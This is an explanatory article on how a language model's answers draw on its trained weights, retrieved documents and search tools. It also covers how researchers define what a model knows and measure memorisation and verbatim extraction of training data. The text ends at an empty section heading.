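# Where a model's knowledge ends and its training data or retrieval corpus begins

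## Where can the content of a model's answer come from?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now use these models to look up facts, as they would an encyclopaedia or a search engine. The claims in a model's answer may come from the model itself, which learned them from an enormous amount of text during training, or from a document that the surrounding software fetched just before the model answered. They may also have no source, because the model produces plausible sentences whether or not it has anything to base them on.

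A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may give different results with and without a search tool. A developer's claim to have removed some knowledge from a model applies only to the model itself, and a search may still retrieve that knowledge. When an answer defames someone or reproduces a copyrighted text, legal responsibility may depend on whether the words came from training or from a retrieved page.

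### Training and the weights

Training starts with text cut into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model reads a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then checks which token came next and adjusts the model to make that token a little more probable, repeating this for trillions of tokens. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Suppose the original text continues with "right" and the untrained model gives that word a probability of 2%. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability, here −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. When training has raised the probability to 60%, the error is about 0.5.

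Training adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of them. Facts get into the weights indirectly, because a model predicts the next word of a biography better if its weights make the right birth year likely. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from the developer of the Claude models, describes the facts a model can recite as a side-effect of learning to predict text. This first and largest stage of training is called pre-training. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with feedback on its outputs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains. Both stages change the weights, so the text used in either counts as training data.

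When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the training data stays with the developer. The program that answers questions consists of the weights and the code that runs them. OpenAI says that after training, the model "does not retain access to data analyzed in training".

A model's weights can take up far less space than its training data. The developers of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, pre-trained it on 5.93 trillion tokens, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts to 23.7 terabytes at four bytes a token. At two bytes each, a common format, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, roughly 1/1,700 of that size. They can't be a copy of all that text, but they could still contain copies of parts of it. OpenAI's explainer says the company's models do not store or retain copies of their training data, which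 the difference in size doesn't establish. The same page describes removing duplicates "to reduce the risk of repeating training data", a risk that would not exist if the models couldn't reproduce any of it. Researchers call the storage of information specific to particular training texts memorisation, and how much of it occurs is an empirical question.

A model also has a training cut-off, the date after which nothing published is in its training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the knowledge cut-off of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's current model for the most demanding work, so the model's weights contain no reports of the US midterm elections of November 2026. Some developers publish two dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the reference page for the preceding version, lists a training data cut-off and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's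 knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both dates are June 2026 for that model, but listing them separately suggests that a model does not always have reliable knowledge of a text in its training data.

### The context

The other source is the context, which is all the text the model receives while it answers. This includes the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, developer instructions at the top that the user doesn't see, and any uploaded or fetched documents. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the text used in training. Current Claude models accept a million tokens, which Anthropic equates to roughly 555,000 words.

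Reading the context does not change the model's weights. When a conversation ends, its content is no longer available to the model unless software saves some of it and puts it into a later context. This is how many chatbots appear to remember their users. In the tutorial's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the model writes a note. On Thursday, the software inserts that note into a new context before the user's first message, with the model's weights unchanged.

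Researchers use "parametric knowledge" for what a model can state or use from its weights alone. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines it as the knowledge that training encodes in the weights. Contextual knowledge is what a model can state or use only because it is in the context. These definitions leave open the harder question of what it takes for a model to "know" something. Every answer depends on the weights, because the model needs them to read the context. Saying that an answer came from the context therefore means only that its specific content, such as a date or name, would have been missing without the context.

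### Fetching documents: retrieval-augmented generation

A model on its own receives whatever the user types. Most people, however, use a system built around a model. The safety report gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components. A system can add a retrieval corpus, a collection of documents that it can search while answering. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching documents relevant to a question and putting them in the context before the model answers.

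*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, and its system is still the clearest example. Its corpus was Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network converted each passage in advance into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the passage is about. When a question arrives, a second network converts it into a vector of the same length. The software scores each passage by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, then keeps the few passages with the highest scores (five or ten during training). It joins each of these passages to the question and passes the result to a language model with 400 million weights, which writes the answer.

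The probability of any particular answer is a sum over the retrieved documents:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(document | question) × p(answer | question, document)

The vertical bar means "given". The software calculates the first factor from the search scores by raising *e* to the power of each score and scaling the results so that they add up to one. The second factor is the probability that the language model would write this answer when given that document. As a made-up example, suppose a search for when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born returns two documents, a biography that gives the year 1916 and an article on information theory, the field Shannon founded, that mentions no birth date.

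| Document | Score | Share from the search | Probability of "1916" with this document | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Information theory article | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | | 0.84 |

In the second row, the article does not give the year, so if the model still writes "1916" 40% of the time, the year must be coming from its weights. The overall probability of "1916" combines both sources. Lewis and colleagues found something similar in the real system. On questions that people had typed into Google, it was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages rather than from memory, but a program that could only copy from the passages would have got none of them right.

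They also showed the opposite by changing the corpus and leaving the weights alone. They listed 82 political offices whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. When they mismatched the corpus and the year, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. For these questions, most of the content came from the documents, and replacing the documents was enough to update the answers.

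### Search agents

The 2020 system searched once for every question, using the question itself as the query. Later systems commonly put the top passages into one context together and omit the explicit sum, but the bigger change is that the model now writes the queries. A search agent is a model running in a loop with a search tool. *Search, Do not Guess* gives the loop as a short algorithm. If the model's output contains a query, the software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and if the output contains only reasoning, the software adds the reasoning. The model then continues from the longer context until it writes an answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

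Several rounds of search are often necessary because, as *SearchSwarm* (2026) points out, writing a good query takes some knowledge of the subject around the answer. To find out where Shannon's doctoral supervisor studied, for example, an agent needs the supervisor's name, which it can get from a first search and use in a second. An agent whose weights already supply the name can skip the first search. Its parametric knowledge has then shaped what ends up in the context, though nothing in the retrieved documents shows this.

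Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search function, describes a commercial product that, as of late 2026, retrieves documents for some questions and not for others. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable, established facts. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and research that compares several things can take ten or more. In recent versions, the model can also write code that filters the results, so a page may turn up in the search but never reach the context.

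### One question, four sources

The documentation's sample exchange is also about Shannon. The model announces a search, sends the query "claude shannon birth date", receives the Wikipedia article, and answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. That sentence could reach a user in at least four ways.

The model could have answered from its weights, without searching. Shannon is well known, so a large training set will contain the date many times. Researchers check for this with a closed-book test, in which they give the model the question but no documents.

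The model could have copied the answer from a fetched page. To do that, it only needs to be able to find a date and a place in an English paragraph, even if its weights hold no information about Shannon. A test that supplies documents or search is an open-book test.

The model could also have combined retrieved text with what is stored in its weights, and this may have happened in the sample exchange. The passage quoted in support of the answer gives Shannon's dates and professions but ends before any mention of a birthplace. "Petoskey" may come from further down the article, since the tool quotes at most 150 characters, or it may come from the weights, and the response doesn't show which. Lewis and colleagues examined a similar case. They had their system write a quiz clue about Hemingway, with one retrieved passage naming *A Farewell to Arms* and another naming *The Sun Also Rises*. The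 system relied heavily on the matching passage as it began each title, but much less after the title's first word. When they gave the words "The Sun" to a version of the model without any documents, it completed the title, so the weights were enough to finish a title that the passage had prompted.

Finally, the model could have invented the answer. A strong model is unlikely to do this for Shannon, but much more likely to for an obscure person. After the words "was born on", the likely next tokens are months and days, whether or not the training data ever mentioned the person's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and all of them got both the title and the year wrong. It also argues mathematically that the standard training objectives would lead to some errors even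 if the training data contained none. An invented answer also comes from the weights, but they supply only the general form of a biography and no information about this person. Invented answers can still be correct, since a blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, and a reader can't distinguish a correct guess from a remembered fact by its wording.

So the same sentence can have four different origins, and the overlap between the training data and the retrieval corpus makes them harder to tell apart. Wikipedia is common in training data and often turns up in searches, so the weights and the fetched page will usually give the same answer. The two sources are easier to distinguish when they disagree. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about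 which disease the inventor Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. The model's closed-book answer, given without the passage, is malaria, and the supplied passage says cholera. An answer of "cholera" then points to the passage, but only for someone who has also run the closed-book test, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

A citation may not show where an answer came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model used. One of its prompts supplies a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and asks for the capital of Uganda. A model that already had the answer in its weights could write "Kampala" and cite the document, and the citation would be correct without being faithful. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often something like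 this happens by changing a fact in the retrieved passages to a false one and asking the question again. If the model repeated the original fact, it could not have got it from the altered passages. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory, and in the four larger models those claims carried citations about as often as claims taken from the passages. The models were small by current standards, with at most about 14 billion weights, and the rate rose when a false date was further from the true one, so the percentages are not estimates for commercial search agents.

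## What does it take to say that a model knows something?

To separate memory from retrieval, researchers first have to decide what a model knows without documents. They usually ask a closed-book question and credit the model with the fact if its answer is correct. This method is easy to run and works on any model, including those whose weights are secret. But a correct answer may be a lucky guess, and the model may answer differently when the question is reworded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is ___" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with Hamburg.

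A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the weights lack the fact, since a bad first token can lead the model into the error. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked 16 open models factual questions, then asked again with the correct answer's first token placed at the start of the reply. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, whereas a random first token lowered accuracy. The opening letters of a name also make it easier to guess, so the researchers compared correct openings with incorrect ones that the model had rated about equally likely. Models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they had some information about the answer and weren't just guessing from the letters.

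### How many right answers are enough?

Asking about a fact in several ways helps, but researchers must then decide how many correct answers to require. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) credit a model with knowing a fact if it gives the right name in response to at least one of three prompts. They needed examples in which the model could only have taken the answer from the context, so they preferred discarding a usable example to including a fact the model might already know.

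Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a much stricter rule and distinguish knowing a fact from encoding it. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model encodes this fact if it can supply the club's name after reading the source text up to that point, typically about 100 words of a Wikipedia article. To know the fact, it must answer four questions without that text: two wordings of where Oasis first played, and two wordings of which band first played at the Boardwalk. The researchers collected eight responses to each question *q* and calculated *g(q)*, the share of gradable responses that were correct. Their definitions are:

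- The model encodes the fact if *g(q)* > 0.5 for at least one of two tasks that include the source text (completing the sentence or answering a question about it).
- The model knows the fact if *g(q)* > 0.5 for all four questions without the source text.

In an evaluation of 13 models on 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. But when they had to answer immediately, they failed the test for knowing on a quarter to a third of the facts. The failure rate fell to 11–12% when they could write out intermediate reasoning first.

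Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model needs only one success to count as encoding a fact but four to count as knowing it. If a model passed each of the four questions 92% of the time, independently, it would pass all four for only 72% of the facts. The source text may also help a model guess the missing name, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Even so, a model that doesn't know a fact by Calderon and colleagues' rule could easily know it by Brink and colleagues' rule, with no change in its weights.

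### Knowledge that a model does not express

All of these tests depend on what a model writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model's internal calculations contain but its answers don't. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a given question, the researchers list plausible answers, pair each correct one with each incorrect one, and give every answer a score using information from the model:

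K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A model that ranks every pair correctly has K = 1. K depends on how the answers are scored, so Gekhman and colleagues compared several scoring methods. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it would write the answer or the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For an internal score, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer is correct, using the model's hidden state (the numbers it calculates while reading the question and answer). They trained the classifier on other questions, so it could not learn the test facts itself.

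One example is asking Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
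| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

In a closed-book test, the model will most likely answer "BMW", which is wrong. It accepts "Volvo Buses" if someone suggests it, but it accepts "BMW Group" just as readily. Only the classifier ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters. On average, K was 40% higher with the classifier than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts.

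This is good evidence that the hidden state contains information that the answers don't, but it shows "knowledge" only in a weak sense. In the Volvo example, the classifier gives the best answer less than an even chance of being correct, and "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". Accuracy was 21.2% for the model's default answers and 23.7% when the classifier chose among the model's own 1,000 answers. It reached 32.0% when the researchers added the true answer to lists that lacked it, but a user would have to know the answer already to do that.

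Hidden knowledge therefore matters little to someone looking up a bus, but more to a developer who wants to be sure that a model can't reveal something sensitive, because a different prompt may bring the information out. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like hidden knowledge may be facts that the model can state only in the right context.

### Definitions from philosophy

Philosophers have long held that knowing something takes more than being right about it. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and worked out what each would require of a language model. They illustrated several of these definitions using Llama 3 8B and the fact that platypuses are mammals.

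The model passed the closed-book test by answering that platypuses are mammals. It also answered correctly that they have fur, which follows from their being mammals. But its next answers, that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, together imply that platypuses are not mammals.

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, and holds that a belief has to fit with the believer's other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that a model that knows a fact must also accept everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. By this definition, Llama 3 does not know that platypuses are mammals.

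A more pragmatic definition, drawn from J. L. Austin, counts a belief as knowledge if it leads to correct predictions about relevant matters. By this definition, the model's belief that "mammals do not lay eggs" is knowledge, since it is true of nearly all mammals and will rarely lead to a wrong prediction.

Another definition, justified true belief, requires a good reason for the belief. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model defined mammals, listed the platypus's mammalian features and noted that the platypus is an exception in some respects. The researchers accepted this as a justification, so the model meets this definition too. However, an explanation written on request may not describe how the model reached its answer.

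Even a justified belief can be true by luck. For example, a man mistakes a distant dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, which is true only because a real one is hidden from his view. Linda Zagzebski's virtue account rules out such cases by requiring that the believer reach the truth because of a sound effort to find it. Testing a model for this might mean tracing its answer to reliable training documents and showing that it can distinguish them from unreliable ones, but there is no established test. Timothy Williamson, whose account is the fifth, holds that knowledge is basic and can't be broken down into belief plus other conditions, which leaves a tester little to measure. Fierro and colleagues recommend using one of the other definitions.

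So the question "Does Llama 3 know that platypuses are mammals?" has at least two correct answers. The strictest definition may be too strict, since many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say, if asked quickly, that mammals don't lay eggs. Taken literally, it would also require anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them. A claim is more useful if it specifies what was tested, for example, that the model classifies platypuses correctly but does not reliably apply the exception when it generalises about mammals.

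Experts don't agree on the definition either. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 62% agreed with the virtue definition and 49% disagreed with defining knowledge as simply true belief, a definition that 52% of the computer scientists accepted. Asked whether language models know things now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, compared with 34% and 31% of the computer scientists. More people in both groups thought models could know things in principle. The survey dates from 2024 and concerned much weaker models, but improvements in models alone will not resolve a disagreement over definitions.

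*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the dispute by assuming that models have no beliefs and assessing whether their outputs, treated as claims, have adequate support. Its example of an unsupported claim is a model that writes "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data. If software had put the tracking record into the context, the same weights could have produced the same sentence with good support. The support would then belong to the whole system, and perhaps the knowledge would too.

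### Is the knower the model or the whole system?

Philosophers had a version of this argument about people and notebooks long before language models. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), argue that a person's mind can include things outside the body. They start from what is now called the parity principle, which holds that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking inside the head. They cite Tetris players, who rotate falling shapes on the screen partly to see whether they will fit. Rotating a shape with the button takes about 0.3 seconds in total, while rotating it mentally takes about a second.

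Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. To visit the museum, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but has 51st Street written in his notebook. He walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that he has a different belief.

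A retrieval system can have twins of this kind. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their system's 2016 copy of Wikipedia with a 2018 copy, it named different political leaders, though its weights were the same. The swap added knowledge of the new leaders only if the knower is the whole system, not the model alone.

Clark and Chalmers count only some of what a person could look up as part of what that person believes. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it's relevant, can easily get information from it, and automatically accepts what he finds. A private corpus, such as a company's own policies, can come close to meeting these conditions, but the open web generally doesn't.

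**Reliable availability.** A company can keep its corpus online and have the software search it for every question, as the 2020 system did, but web pages change or disappear, and commercial models often answer without searching. *The Library Theorem* (2026), a paper on models that look things up in indexed files, argues that a model and its file store form a new cognitive system only if the model consults the store. In its experiment with encyclopaedia content, the model's familiarity with the material interfered with the lookup procedure. So a private corpus can also fail this condition if the model tends to answer from memory.

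**Easy access.** One search of a small, well-organised corpus may be enough, though it can miss the right passage. On the web, a complicated question may take many searches, and some pages are behind paywalls. Clark and Chalmers are reluctant to say that a person believes something if retrieving it is a hard struggle with mixed results.

**Automatic endorsement.** A company may reasonably want its system to accept company policies without question. The web contains mistakes, advertising and deliberate deception, so a careful system should compare sources and reject some of them. The better it does this, the less it treats the web the way Otto treats his notebook, which he trusts without checking.

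Clark and Chalmers mention a fourth condition, which they consider debatable, that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason. Notes that a model saves for later conversations come closest to meeting this condition. A company's corpus usually contains documents that people chose, but nobody has endorsed the web as a whole. They thought that the internet would probably fail several of the conditions for most people, but that certain files on a person's own computer might qualify.

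The main objection is that using something regularly doesn't make it part of you. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They call the mistake of treating whatever is coupled to a thinker as part of that thinker the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerves that lead to a muscle are coupled to it and make it contract, but they aren't part of it. Likewise, a corpus could determine every detail of a model's answer and still be a separate thing the model uses.

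Adams and Aizawa say that the extended-mind view needs an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition involves "non-derived" content, whose meaning doesn't depend on social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do only because English speakers use them that way, so on this view the notebook is not part of his mind. The same would be true of a retrieval corpus. It's less clear what the proposal implies about a model's weights, which are not written in any language but were learned from text.

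One reply is that Otto's notebook counts because it stores the address and guides his actions as a memory would. A rock that he always carried would not count, so the argument doesn't rely on coupling alone. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, agree that the main argument avoids the fallacy, but add the condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding and argues that the demand for non-derived content rules out extended minds only when combined with implausible further claims. Clark has also imagined a Martian whose brain stores exact images of pages of text. We would surely call that memory, although the words on the pages have conventional meanings.

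The reply answers the charge of a simple fallacy, but it doesn't settle where a mind ends. Both sides also start from a person who clearly has a mind, whereas it's disputed whether a language model has one to extend. The parallel with Otto can at least show that "the system knows our refund policy" can be a reasonable description when the model always consults a reliable corpus, and that "the system knows everything on the web" is not. The system may also include the user. Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) treats people who work with AI as hybrid thinking systems, in which the model has the role of the notebook.

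### What a model can find out

A system may be able to answer a question without having the answer in its weights or its documents. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, divide information into five kinds according to what a model would have to do to get it:

| Kind | How the model gets the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answers immediately from its weights | The capital of France |
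| Deliberative | Works it out in intermediate steps | How many video games someone has after selling two of three and buying three packs of four |
| Documentary | Looks it up in existing documents | How the latest official guidelines code acute bronchitis |
| Institutional | Asks a person who knows something unwritten | Who in an organisation can best help a product idea get approved |
| Experimental | Carries out a new investigation | Whether brain activity can be turned directly into video of a dream |

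Direct and deliberative knowledge are intrinsic to the model, and the other three kinds are extrinsic. The same information can be a different kind of knowledge for different models. The symptoms of a heart disease may be direct knowledge for a model trained on medical texts and documentary knowledge for one that was not. The kind can also change over time. If the person who knows how to get a product approved writes the procedure down, it becomes documentary knowledge.

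The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic knowledge still depends on how researchers test for it. Gemma 2 9B would have to look up who makes the Volvo B58 if judged by its most likely answer, which is wrong, but its hidden state favours the correct one. The boundary between direct and deliberative knowledge is also less clear than the examples suggest. The video-game question requires arithmetic, but Calderon and colleagues found that in models built for step-by-step reasoning, thinking also recovered 40–65% of the single facts that the models encoded but could not reliably state immediately. These questions required no multi-step deduction, so the extra steps probably helped the models recall the facts.

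## How much of its training data does a model store?

A model can store a fact, such as Shannon's birth date, without storing any of the sentences it learned the fact from. It can also store sentences word for word. The weights are too small to contain all of a large training set, so researchers study how much of it a model stores and which texts it stores. They have measured the total by training small models on data whose information content they know exactly. To find particular texts, they try to get models to reproduce them.

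### How many bits a weight can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by compression. Any program that predicts text can also compress it. A text with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so a better prediction gives a shorter code. If a trained model makes the code for a text much shorter, the model holds information that helps to predict that text.

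That information need not be specific to the text. One of their examples is a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that had learned to multiply could predict those digits without ever having seen them. Morris and colleagues therefore bring in a second model, the reference model, which has usually trained on much more data and stands for what general knowledge of language can predict. They then define:

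unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

In practice, "with both models" means using whichever of the two gives the text the higher probability. Suppose a passage takes 180 bits with the reference model and 130 with the model under test. The 50-bit difference is unintended memorisation, meaning information about that particular passage. If the passage took 200 bits with the model under test, unintended memorisation would be zero. Morris and colleagues call the rest of what a model contributes generalisation, which is information about how texts of that kind are produced.

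With real text, the result depends on the choice of reference model. The capacity experiment removed generalisation altogether by using random training sequences, each with 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. That is 11 bits per token, or 704 bits per sequence. Since there is no pattern to learn, a model can shorten a sequence's encoding only by storing the sequence itself.

They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The models stored small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the amount they stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences, or 3.65 bits per weight. The average over all the models was 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so most of the extra precision added no storage. Their overall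 estimate is about 3.6 bits per weight, and the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, arrived at 2 bits per weight by counting only the bits needed to specify facts. They invented people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, and trained models on short biographies stating these facts. For example, a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities counts as 16 bits, and one of 300 universities as about 8. Each person comes to roughly 47 bits, excluding the name. The place of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. In the main experiments, the software chose and ordered the sentences afresh each time a biography appeared, so storing the exact wording would have been little use. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that this storage is not "word-by-word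 memorization", since the models can give the facts in answer to questions.

The 3.6-bit figure therefore measures storage of exact sequences with no structure, and the 2-bit figure measures storage of facts that a model has to pick out of varying sentences. The 2-bit figure leaves out whatever the weights store about the sentences themselves. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is a reasonable rough guide to size. But the figures can't be added together, because facts and verbatim text take up the same capacity in the weights.

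Both figures are also close to ceilings, because few web pages are repeated in training as often as the data in these experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per weight only after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. When the researchers mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Labelling the useful text, much as a web address labels a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so even a set of four million sequences went through the model about 500 times.

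### What the average hides

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the training data, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or about one yes-or-no answer per 500 tokens. This is only a rough estimate, because the 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million weights and may not hold for a model 400 times larger.

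Such a model could still store a lot of text in 3.6 gigabytes. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes, and ordinary compression might reduce that to 200, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold some 18,000 compressed novels. Storing a hundred of them would take about 0.6% of the model's capacity. Those hundred novels would make up only about a millionth of its training tokens, so storing them would barely change an average taken over the whole training set.

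Models store some training texts more fully than others. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million weights on more deduplicated web text than it could hold. It tended to memorise the texts with the rarest words most. The training set was mostly English, but 17 of the 20 most memorised sequences contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. This is probably because what a model learns from English pages helps little in predicting a Japanese page, so storing the Japanese page reduces the model's error more.

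They also found that once the data exceeded the model's capacity, the model memorised less of each text and became better at predicting text it had not seen. They suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to use the same information for many texts, which is what generalising requires.

### Getting a text back out

A model's capacity limits how much it can store but doesn't show which texts it has stored. To find that out, researchers rely mainly on extraction, which means getting the model to output a training text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A text can be extracted only if the model has memorised it, but the model may never output some of the texts it has memorised.

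The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. The software usually uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so a single run gives a yes-or-no result.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how testing with greedy decoding can miss a memorised text. In its example, the open model Pythia 12B put the correct token first at every step of the continuation except the 37th, where the correct token ranked second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and diverged from the text. When each token was instead sampled from the 40 likeliest according to its probability, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole continuation.

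The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated on the assumption that all the earlier ones were correct:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can calculate its chance of reproducing a 50-token passage in one pass, without generating anything. They multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens, so the result shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To reach 16.2%, it has to average more than 96% per token.

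If each attempt produces the text with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.162, it takes about six attempts on average to see the text, and 17 attempts give a 95% chance. The yes-or-no test would have recorded this passage as not extractable.

The length of the continuation matters because a short match may be a coincidence. Cooper gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's usual minimum. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested shorter continuations in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data of the open model OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cut-off. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages exactly, but also 1.8% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised.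 So good prediction, without memorisation, accounts for about a quarter of the matches on training passages. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single match on text that was probably in the training data.

This problem affects a much-discussed claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts. Cooper objects that the measure counts any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts for each excerpt. For a typical book, this means searching about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts also include detailed summaries of the excerpts, which may reveal some of the wording. Cooper accepts the paper's separate finding that models reproduced hundreds of consecutive words. But without a comparison using books the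 models were not trained on, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorisation.

Requiring an exact match underestimates how much a model stores, because a long reproduction with one changed comma counts as a failure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that 1.42% of Wikipedia sequences were extractable from OLMo 2 32B word for word, and 2.57% when small differences were allowed.

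### Repetition and model size

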